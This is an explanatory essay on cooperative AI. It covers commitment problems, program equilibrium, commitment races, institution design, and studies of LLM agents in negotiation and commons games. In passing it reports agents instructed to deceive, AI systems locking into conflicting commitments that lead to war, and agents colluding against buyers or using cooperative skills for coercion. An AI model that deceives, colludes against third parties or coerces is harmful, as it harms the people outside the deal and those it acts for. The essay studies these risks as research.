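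Few of these negotiations involved anything a person owned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in plain language, without a set protocol or human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial runs, some employees had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. They were volunteers at the company that made the agents, so their ratings are weak evidence about other customers. The price gap is better evidence because the models were assigned at random. People who can't see such a gap have no reason to ask for a better agent.

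## How can agents make promises that others can rely on?

Better understanding and clearer messages can't get the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, because they already know everything about the game. One player can say "I'll cooperate" and mean it, but the other still does better by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues call this a commitment problem, an inability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe.

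"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gives the example of a driver who is blocking the road while she waits for a parking space. She would let the car behind her pass if she could trust its driver not to take the space. In his talk *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assigns payoffs to a similar game. If the first driver stays put, she gets 3 and the second driver gets 0. If she moves aside and he drives past, she gets 4 and he gets 1. But once she has moved, he can take the space, which gives him 3 and her 0. She expects this and stays put, so each of them gets one point less than if she had moved and he had driven past.

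### Why rational parties fight

War poses the same puzzle on a larger scale. It destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Dafoe and colleagues take from the political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) the thesis that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 30. They might still fight if they misjudge their strength, which is an information problem. If each thinks it would win 80% of the time, each expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war, and no split of 100 can satisfy both.

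Suppose the two countries agree about their strength today, but both know that one is growing and will certainly win any war fought next year. The other country expects a payoff of 30 from fighting now. If it waits, its rival can demand everything. The rising country would promise an even split to avoid war today, but next year it would have an incentive to break that promise. The declining country therefore attacks now, even though both countries fully understand the situation.

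A third possible cause is an indivisible prize, such as a throne. Two claimants could toss a coin for it, which is worth 50 to each on average, more than the 30 each would expect from a war. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting. The toss works only if both can commit to accepting the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem too.

The thesis doesn't cover leaders who fight out of anger. Information and commitment problems also overlap in practice, and solving one can sometimes remove the need to solve the other. For example, a seller who can't prove that a car is sound can offer a binding warranty instead.

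### A promise with a condition

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, making a promise can leave a player worse off than making none. If Row is bound to cooperate whatever Column does, Column defects and Row gets −0.5.

Suppose instead that Row is bound to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect otherwise. Column now gets 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so Column cooperates and both get 1. The promise has to be binding, because Row would still gain half a point by breaking it. In some other games, an unconditional promise is enough. In the parking game, for example, the second driver only has to bind himself to drive past.

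Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, and an agent can often make one by doing something that is hard to undo. For example, a large shop that signs a long lease in a new development gives smaller shops a reason to move there too. Committing to a whole pattern of responses is much harder, and the agenda suggests that most conditional commitments in society may be multilateral, as legal contracts are.

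*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. Each shop makes this conditional commitment alone, but if they all do, none can win customers by cutting prices, so all can charge what a monopolist would, at their customers' expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of a compact among US states, each of which pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same.

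Small unconditional commitments can sometimes replace a conditional one. In a scheme Conitzer describes, two players take turns adding a line to their programs, and each line means "with probability 40%, cooperate; otherwise go on to the next line". With the agenda's payoffs, if Row adds the first line and Column refuses to add any, Column can get at most 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 by defecting. If both keep adding lines, the probability that they cooperate approaches 1, and so does each player's payoff. Neither player has to risk much by trusting the other. However, the scheme fails if both players know which line will be the last, because the player who had to add it would gain by refusing.

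### What makes a promise binding

A commitment device can remove options or change their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any penalty for defecting above half a point makes cooperation the better choice. The penalty must apply to both players, or the exempt player will exploit the other.

The agenda discusses reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as sources of pressure to keep promises. A party with a good reputation has something to lose by cheating even a stranger. Delegation means handing the decision to a trusted third party. Suppose this mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by refusing. If Column doesn't, Row loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for Row, as Row would have done anyway.

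Courts usually enforce contracts. A smart contract is a program, typically run on a shared network of computers, that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. Each player could deposit 0.6 with the program and get it back only by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that such tools would allow contracts without a central authority. This is plausible when the promised act is a digital payment that the program can check. If the promise is to repair a roof, somebody has to report whether the repair was done, and both parties have to trust the report.

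Trusted hardware is designed to let others check what program it is running and to prevent its owner from secretly changing that program. This matters a great deal when the promise is itself a program.

### Programs that read each other

Row's conditional promise worked because only Row made one. If both players promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting.

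*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses that player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 1. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 0. Neither player has a reason to switch, so they can cooperate even if they meet only once.

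This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote the same rule in different programming languages would never cooperate.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulation starts another and none ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating how the other program plays against it and copying that move. If the probability is 5%, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average until one cooperates outright, and every level above copies it. Against a program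 that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time and loses 0.025 on average.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. If the system of arithmetic FairBot uses for its proofs is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

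Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and X is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

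FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with FairBot.

| Program | Against the same program written differently | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
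|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Almost always defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Searching for proofs can be extremely slow, though Barasz and colleagues note that a version with a long enough limit on proof length would also work. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of designs that one would expect to defect against each other but that cooperate, and the reverse. A person who can read both programs may therefore still not know whether a deal is safe.

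The ability to commit also doesn't determine how agents share the gains. Suppose Column's program defects 60% of the time if Row's program always cooperates with it, and defects every time otherwise. Row gets an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 by always cooperating and at most 0 otherwise, while Column gets an average of 1.3 if Row always cooperates. With a suitable program for Row, this outcome is also a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's general theorem allows a wide range of such outcomes, including very unequal ones.

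### Language models that write the programs

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters to make program equilibrium practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

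That result is impressive, but it isn't enough for a commitment. If two agents each misread the other 12% of the time, independently, both are right only 77% of the time. The question was also too easy in one respect, because a program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection both count as cooperative. An agent deciding whether to keep a promise needs to know which one it is facing.

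Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, with ten rounds of the base game at each stage. Before writing a new program, each agent could see its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

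In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Their programs examined the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents kept adapting to their opponents' code, but their programs mostly responded to past moves. This is weak evidence that readable code can make promises binding, because ten rounds of play already give both sides a reason to cooperate, and a one-shot game would have been a better test.

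The researchers also simulated a population in which agents with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Readable code did not reliably favour cooperation, even though the researchers assumed that the displayed code was the code that would run.

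### When both sides commit

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who can make a binding conditional promise helps both sides. Chicken is less forgiving. The agenda's payoffs are:

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row drives straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time, so they crash one time in four. Swerving then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and driving straight has the same expected value, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

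If Row visibly locks the steering wheel, Column's best reply is to swerve. Row gets 1.5, Column gets 0.5, and nobody crashes. If both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they are certain to crash.

Suppose both drivers have a lock, and each must decide whether to use it without seeing the other's decision. If neither uses it, they play as before and get 0.75 each.

| | Column locks | Column waits |
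|---|---|---|
| Row locks | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Row waits | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is another game of Chicken. It has an equilibrium in which each driver locks 60% of the time, since locking then pays 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and waiting pays 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both lock in 36% of cases, and another 4% end in a crash after neither does. The locks have raised the chance of a crash from 25% to 40% and cut each driver's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.6. (There are also equilibria in which one driver locks and the other waits, but nothing tells the drivers which of them should wait.)

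*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raised this worry about advanced AI on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, more than a year before the agenda appeared. Agents that care only about consequences will give in to credible threats, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Who commits first matters less than who has learned of whose commitment.

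In one of the post's examples, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their earlier decisions commit them to war.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even highly intelligent agents could fall into this trap, because the pressure is to commit before doing the thinking that would reveal the danger. It adds that software can bind itself more firmly than people can, by changing its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was a big one, and the argument is much stronger as a warning about a possible trap than as a forecast. But it does give a reason to doubt that better commitment devices will bring cooperation, since the two drivers know all the payoffs and can bind themselves perfectly, yet they crash.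 A defender of Fearon and Powell can say that the drivers lacked information about each other's commitments. In that case, the ability to commit can do harm unless each side can see the other's commitments in time.

Dafoe and colleagues briefly note that moving in sequence carries less risk of miscoordination, but they don't develop the point. Several replies to it are possible.

An agent could discourage unfair commitments by making sure the other side gains nothing from them. Suppose Row always swerves when Column is bound to swerve, but swerves slightly less than two thirds of the time when Column has locked the wheel. Column's expected payoff from locking is then slightly less than 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, the payoff if both swerve. Column has no reason to lock if it knows Row's policy, but if it locked earlier, expecting Row to give in, the two will crash more than a third of the time. The policy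 also requires both sides to roughly agree on what is fair.

Another proposal is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that agents can see whether their commitments conflict and withdraw them if they do. This would prevent crashes that happen because the drivers did not know about each other's commitments, but everyone would have to adopt the rule, and each driver might still wait for the other to withdraw.

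Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are working on a more modest remedy, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. For example, the drivers could keep their locks but fit brakes that work only when both drivers have locked their wheels, so that each gets 0.2 instead of 0 in that case. If each still locks 60% of the time, each driver's average payoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.67.

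Safer conflict may tempt both sides to demand more. If the drivers adjust to the brakes, the equilibrium rate of locking rises to about 71%, and the average payoff falls to about 0.57, lower than without brakes. The remedy therefore depends on keeping the parties' demands from rising in response. It may also be hard to find, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards and showed that in some settings even determining whether one exists is computationally hard. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to test whether current models behave or reason in ways that would rule out such improvements.

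The agenda's distinction between unilateral and multilateral commitments suggests another safeguard. A contract that both drivers must sign can't start a race, because neither can use it to surprise the other. But either driver can refuse to sign, and the contract offers no protection while either can still lock a steering wheel alone.

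## What can norms, rules and institutions add?

A law against locking the steering wheel would protect both drivers in the game of Chicken, but neither driver can make one alone. Dafoe and colleagues call such shared structures "institutions", which range from unplanned habits to written laws.

The simplest institutions are conventions, patterns of behavior that last because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. The convention about which side of the road to drive on needs little enforcement, because drivers who ignore it endanger themselves. Norms add social rewards and punishments, which matter when people would gain by breaking the pattern. Someone who jumps a queue gets served sooner, but the anger of the others deters most people from doing it. Formal rules, such as those in a constitution, also assign roles, powers and penalties. An institution can change its form over time.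 People who swap files online may start by refusing to share with anyone who doesn't share back, and the network's designers may later build that refusal into the software.

Some institutions help players settle on one equilibrium of the game they are already in. Others change the game by altering its payoffs or linking it to other games. Dafoe and colleagues give trade negotiations under the World Trade Organization as an example of linking.

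In his talk at the 2020 workshop, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, Fearon thought it fairly clear how AI could help agents do well under given rules, but less clear how it could help design better rules. He asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". The agenda reports his conjecture that changing the rules of the game is the harder and more important problem.

The Prisoner's Dilemma supports the claim that institutions are important. Two self-interested players who play it once get 0 each, however skilled they are, but with a modest penalty for defecting they cooperate and get 1 each. Institutions are hard to design because the designer has to predict how everybody will respond to the new rules. People who would gain from different rules will also disagree about which to adopt, so choosing an institution is often itself a mixed-motive game.

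### Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma

One way to change the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat it with no known last round. Suppose a point in the next round is worth d points now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. This factor can represent impatience or the chance of another round.

Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

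1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

A player who defects gets 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

1/(1 − d) ≥ 1.5, which means d ≥ 1/3.

The threat to defect forever is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can't gain by cooperating. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players would still want to follow their strategies after any history of play, so every threat would be worth carrying out.

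Permanent retaliation is harsh because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving because it responds only to the other player's last move. Dafoe and colleagues call it a subgame-perfect equilibrium that supports cooperation, but with their payoffs it is one only if d is exactly 1/3.

To see why, suppose both players use tit-for-tat and Column defects once. In the next round Row is supposed to defect in return, while Column copies Row's earlier move and cooperates. They then swap roles in every round, so from the moment Row retaliates, Row gets 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and so on. The total is worth

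(1.5 − 0.5d)/(1 − d²).

If Row overlooks the defection and cooperates instead, both players return to steady cooperation, which is worth 1/(1 − d), or (1 + d)/(1 − d²). Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only if

1.5 − 0.5d ≥ 1 + d, which means d ≤ 1/3.

But Column's original defection also gave Column payoffs of 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and so on. For Column to have no reason to defect, steady cooperation must be worth at least as much, which requires d ≥ 1/3. Both conditions hold only when d is 1/3, where both players are indifferent between their options. If d is 0.9, forgiving is worth 10 to Row and retaliating about 5.5, so Row would rather forgive, and a Column who knows this can defect without fear of retaliation.

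The mistake doesn't undermine the agenda's wider point, because other forgiving rules work. For example, the players could agree that after a defection they both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating. A player who cheats gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the rule deters cheating if d is at least 1/2. Neither player can gain by cooperating alone in the punishment round, so the threat is credible. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule doesn't require the offender to cooperate while being punished, so it doesn't set off a chain of retaliation.

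Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because defecting in every round is still an equilibrium whatever the value of d. The players also need a norm that leads them to expect cooperation from each other.

### Reputation among strangers

A buyer and a seller who meet only once on a website can't retaliate against each other later, but a reputation system can make other people do it for them. Dafoe and colleagues mention eBay and Amazon, where such systems are already common, and call for more research comparing different designs.

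The same payoffs show what a good design needs. Suppose players meet a new partner in every round, and everyone defects for ever against a player with a recorded defection. Let q be the chance that a defection gets onto the record. A player who defects gains 0.5 now and risks, with probability q, losing all future cooperation, which is worth d/(1 − d). The system deters defection if

q × d/(1 − d) ≥ 0.5, which means d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

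If every defection is recorded, d must be at least 1/3, as before. If only one in ten is, d must be at least 0.83. The system also has to distinguish cheating from justified punishment, or the people who enforce the norm will ruin their own records. A cheat who can come back under a new name loses very little. This is probably a bigger problem with software agents than with people, because software agents are easy to copy and rename. The agenda lists verifying agents' identities among the tasks for AI research.

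### Agents that share a resource

Early researchers often built norms into their agents so that the agents wouldn't have to negotiate while they worked. Later researchers let agents learn norms from experience, for example in grid worlds like Gathering. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat and Beattie (2017) studied learning agents that shared a resource, because human societies sometimes manage fisheries and pastures well even though standard theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin them. Dafoe and colleagues wanted agents that could apply a norm in new circumstances and with new partners.

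Language models let researchers study agents that discuss their norms. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim for this purpose. In its fishery, agents decide simultaneously how much to catch, then talk freely. They repeat this for 12 months or until the fish run out. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses this fishery.

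Suppose five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every month and each gets 120 tonnes over the year. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50. When they each try to take 15 again, they empty the lake and get only 10 each, so each ends up with 25 tonnes in total.

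In the 2024 experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. A prompt about what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last four months longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt gave the agents the harvest level above which the stock would shrink. They no longer had to do the hardest part of the calculation, so the improvement suggests that many agents had overused the resource because they didn't foresee the result. Models have become much better at calculation and planning since 2024, so these survival rates are a poor guide to current systems.

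People also find it hard to manage a shared resource. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020), Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues had 16 groups in China and 15 in Spain harvest a virtual forest. Only one group in each country settled on the harvest that gives the highest sustainable yield. That is a stricter test than whether the resource survives, so the figures don't show that people do worse than language models.

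In GovSim the researchers set the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) describes a version in which the agents write their own laws. A program checks each proposal and returns faulty ones for revision, the agents vote, and the simulation carries out the laws that pass. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when resources were abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was severe enough to be fatal.

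The result under abundance is good evidence that agents can design useful rules as well as follow them. But the simulation executes the laws itself, so the agents don't have to enforce them, which is often the hardest part for people. The result under scarcity is less surprising, because a rule can stop a group from wasting food but can't feed everyone when there isn't enough. A collapse is a failure of cooperation only if the agents could have avoided it, so *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, calculates whether a planner could have sustained the supply.

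These experiments also leave out most differences in power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives every agent the same rights, and proposes a simulation in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. This is a harder test of an institution, because the powerful agent has the least to gain from following the rules.

### Votes and auctions

A central authority can ask everyone what they want and then decide for the group. Social choice theory studies methods for doing this, such as voting. Suppose three friends are planning a day out:

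| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | Museum | Park |
| Ben | Museum | Park | Beach |
| Cleo | Park | Beach | Museum |

In a group of three people, two prefer the beach to the museum, two prefer the museum to the park, and two prefer the park to the beach. Whichever they choose, a majority would prefer another option.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose we want to combine people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. The method should work whatever the individual rankings are. It should put X above Y if everybody does, and its order of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always decide.

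Researchers have found ways round this by giving up one of the conditions. For example, suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their favourite. If they set it to the middle request, nobody gains by lying. The flatmate who wants 23 can ask for 30, but the middle request is still 20.

Another approach is to collect more information than a ranking. The agenda's example is Polis, an online platform that tries to model people's preferences from many sources, including opinions in their own words. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't directly limit such a method. But if a method lets people express how strongly they feel, they can exaggerate.

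Mechanism design looks for rules that remove the temptation to lie. In a second-price auction, a well-known example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values a painting at 10 and Ben values it at 8. If both bid honestly, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2. Bidding 9 or 12 would make no difference to her, because she would still win and pay 8. Bidding 7 would lose her the painting. Ben gains nothing by bidding honestly, but to win he would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for something he values at 8.

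The argument works for any values. Your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay, so you want to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below your value. An honest bid achieves this without guessing what others will do. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, Ana would want to bid just enough to beat Ben. If she guessed wrong and bid 7, Ben could win with 7.5, and the painting would go to the person who values it less.

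The second-price rule also has weaknesses. Ana and Ben could agree beforehand that Ben will bid nothing, and a dishonest auctioneer could invent a bid of 9.90 to make Ana pay more. Bidding honestly is safe only if the bidders can trust the auctioneer, so this institution depends on a commitment too.

### Rules that machines design

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that people could decide what an institution should achieve and leave the design to an AI system. They cited *The AI Economist*, in which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy. Four agents with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. The program sets tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten periods and divides the revenue equally. The agents learn to earn income without too much effort, and the program learns to balance equality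 and total income.

The planner's score, equality multiplied by total income, was 16% higher than under the Saez formula, a rule from economics that calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. Compared with no taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. For example, suppose the first 10 coins earned in each period are taxed at 50% and any further coins at 20%. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, but one that earns 20 in one period and nothing in the other pays only 7. The planner still did well against this behaviour, though it had been given no information in advance that agents might try it.

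The 16% advantage disappeared when Zheng and colleagues had groups of four people play a simplified version for money, under a fixed tax schedule from the simulation. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on the same measure, though it beat every alternative on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. Human players also blocked each other's access to resources, which the simulated agents did not. The advantage also depended on the size of the economy. In the follow-up *The AI Economist* (2021), the lead over the Saez formula was over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

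*TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the tax planner and also reports better results than the Saez formula in simulation. These results are not a reason to adopt a learned tax policy. Zheng and colleagues didn't endorse theirs for real use, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), another paper from the project, calls its work a "proof of concept".

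Zheng and colleagues chose the planner's goal themselves, whereas Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let players' votes decide it. In each round of their game, one player got 10 coins and the other three each got the same number, from 2 to 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. If the fund is split equally, a player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 back, so the game is a social dilemma.

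The researchers trained networks to play and vote like people, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule for dividing the fund that would win these simulated votes. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival one, then voted on which to use for a final round.

| Rival to the learned rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Each player's own contribution plus growth | 60.8% |
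| Shares based on the fraction of coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees trained for the task | 63.3% |

The learned rule was close to the third rival, so it gave more credit to a player who contributed 2 coins out of 2 than to one who contributed 5 out of 10. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rival disappeared when starting wealth was most unequal.

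Another version of the rule, trained with simulated players who only maximised their own income, mostly paid the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. People preferred the version based on human data by 57.2% to 42.8%. This is good evidence that a designer needs to know how people actually behave. The study also partly answers Fearon's question, since a program designed a rule that people liked better than what trained human referees did. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that wins a majority can still be unfair to a minority. They also reject AI government and present their method as a research tool.

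### Would people accept a rule they can't understand?

Dafoe and colleagues worried that machine learning might produce institutions that work better but are harder to understand, and whose properties nobody can prove. They asked how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for their simplicity and transparency. They took the growing mistrust of elections in several countries as a sign that simplicity and transparency matter a great deal.

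In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested a learned rule in a game where this worry applies. In each round, a manager gives four players units from a shared pool of up to 200, and each player decides how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool runs out.

The researchers compared four managers, each with 40 groups of people. Equal shares encouraged players to return little, and only 5% of these games reached round 40 with all four players active. Shares proportional to what players had just returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing to return later. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of games.

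The fourth manager was a neural network trained to maximise what players took home. Players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other managers, and the gains were more equal. The network shared more equally when the pool was full. It also cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. This approach punishes defection and then forgives it, like a good norm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

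The network's policy was still hard to explain, so the researchers built a simple imitation. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. If the pool holds R units, the equal part is

(R/200)²².

When the pool is full, the rule divides all of it equally. The portion divided equally is 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180, and close to zero at 150. So the rule rewards contributors until the pool is nearly full, and then includes everyone again.

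The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), reports further experiments with people. The simple rule did about as well as the network and produced more equal gains. Players later earned slightly more in total under a retrained network, but they still preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. Before the first comparison, the researchers explained the simple rule to players, which may account for some of its popularity, though only an explainable rule can have this advantage.

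These results support the agenda's concern that people care about more than performance, since players preferred the rule that earned them less. They also suggest using a network to discover a good policy and then looking for a simple rule that does nearly the same. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) makes explainability an aim from the start, in a game where each player shares resources with neighbours. Finding a simple rule worked in the pool game because most of the network's success came from responding to a single number, the size of the pool. A tax system or a constitution depends on far more than one number, so a rule simple enough to explain may lose much of what a network had learned.

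## Could better cooperation among machines do harm?

Near the end of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", Dafoe and colleagues worry that cooperation can hurt people who have no part in it, that the skills it requires are also useful for coercion, and that it often depends on punishment or rivalry. An auction can illustrate the first worry. If Ana and Ben agree beforehand that Ben will bid nothing, Ana can share what she saves with him. They are cooperating in the agenda's sense because both can gain, but the seller loses money.

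### Harm to people outside the deal

Online black markets use reputation systems and cryptocurrencies to help criminals deal with each other. Interest groups work together to move wealth from the rest of society to themselves, and a country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. Collusion is cooperation that undermines useful competition, as when students share answers in an exam or firms agree on prices.

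Cooperation between sellers can harm buyers. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and buyers purchase 100 − p units at price p. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. If they agree to charge 50, they sell 50 units and earn a total of 2,500.

| | Price of 0 | Price of 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 2,500 | +2,500 |
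| Buyers' gain | 5,000 | 1,250 | −3,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,750 | −1,250 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. They lose 2,500 by paying more. They lose another 1,250, which nobody receives, because they no longer buy 50 units that gave them an average gain of 25 each.

The two sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 1,250 by keeping to the agreed price, but a seller who secretly charged 49.99 would take nearly the whole 2,500. If both undercut, they end up with nothing. Everyone else is better off if the sellers never find a way out of their dilemma, but repetition helps them just as it helps anyone else. If any price cut would lead them to compete for ever, colluding is worthwhile when

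1,250/(1 − d) ≥ 2,500, which means d ≥ 1/2,

where d is the discount factor.

### Skills that also serve threats

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another party through threats or force. An agent that understands others well can find their weak points, and one that has learned to send messages others believe can also deceive them. Commitment devices make both promises and threats believable, and people who know how to design institutions can design them to secure obedience. Unlike a deal, which at least benefits the parties who make it, coercion may not benefit everyone involved.

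Researchers can't leave coercion out, because much cooperation relies on it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players cooperate because each would punish the other for defecting. People who sign a contract agree that a court may penalise them if they break it, and the court's power depends on the state's control of force.

Competition between groups has been one of the main reasons for cooperation within them, so "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" suggests that strong competition might be a good way to teach agents cooperative skills. But agents trained this way would probably also learn to compete and coerce.

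### Is more cooperation good on balance?

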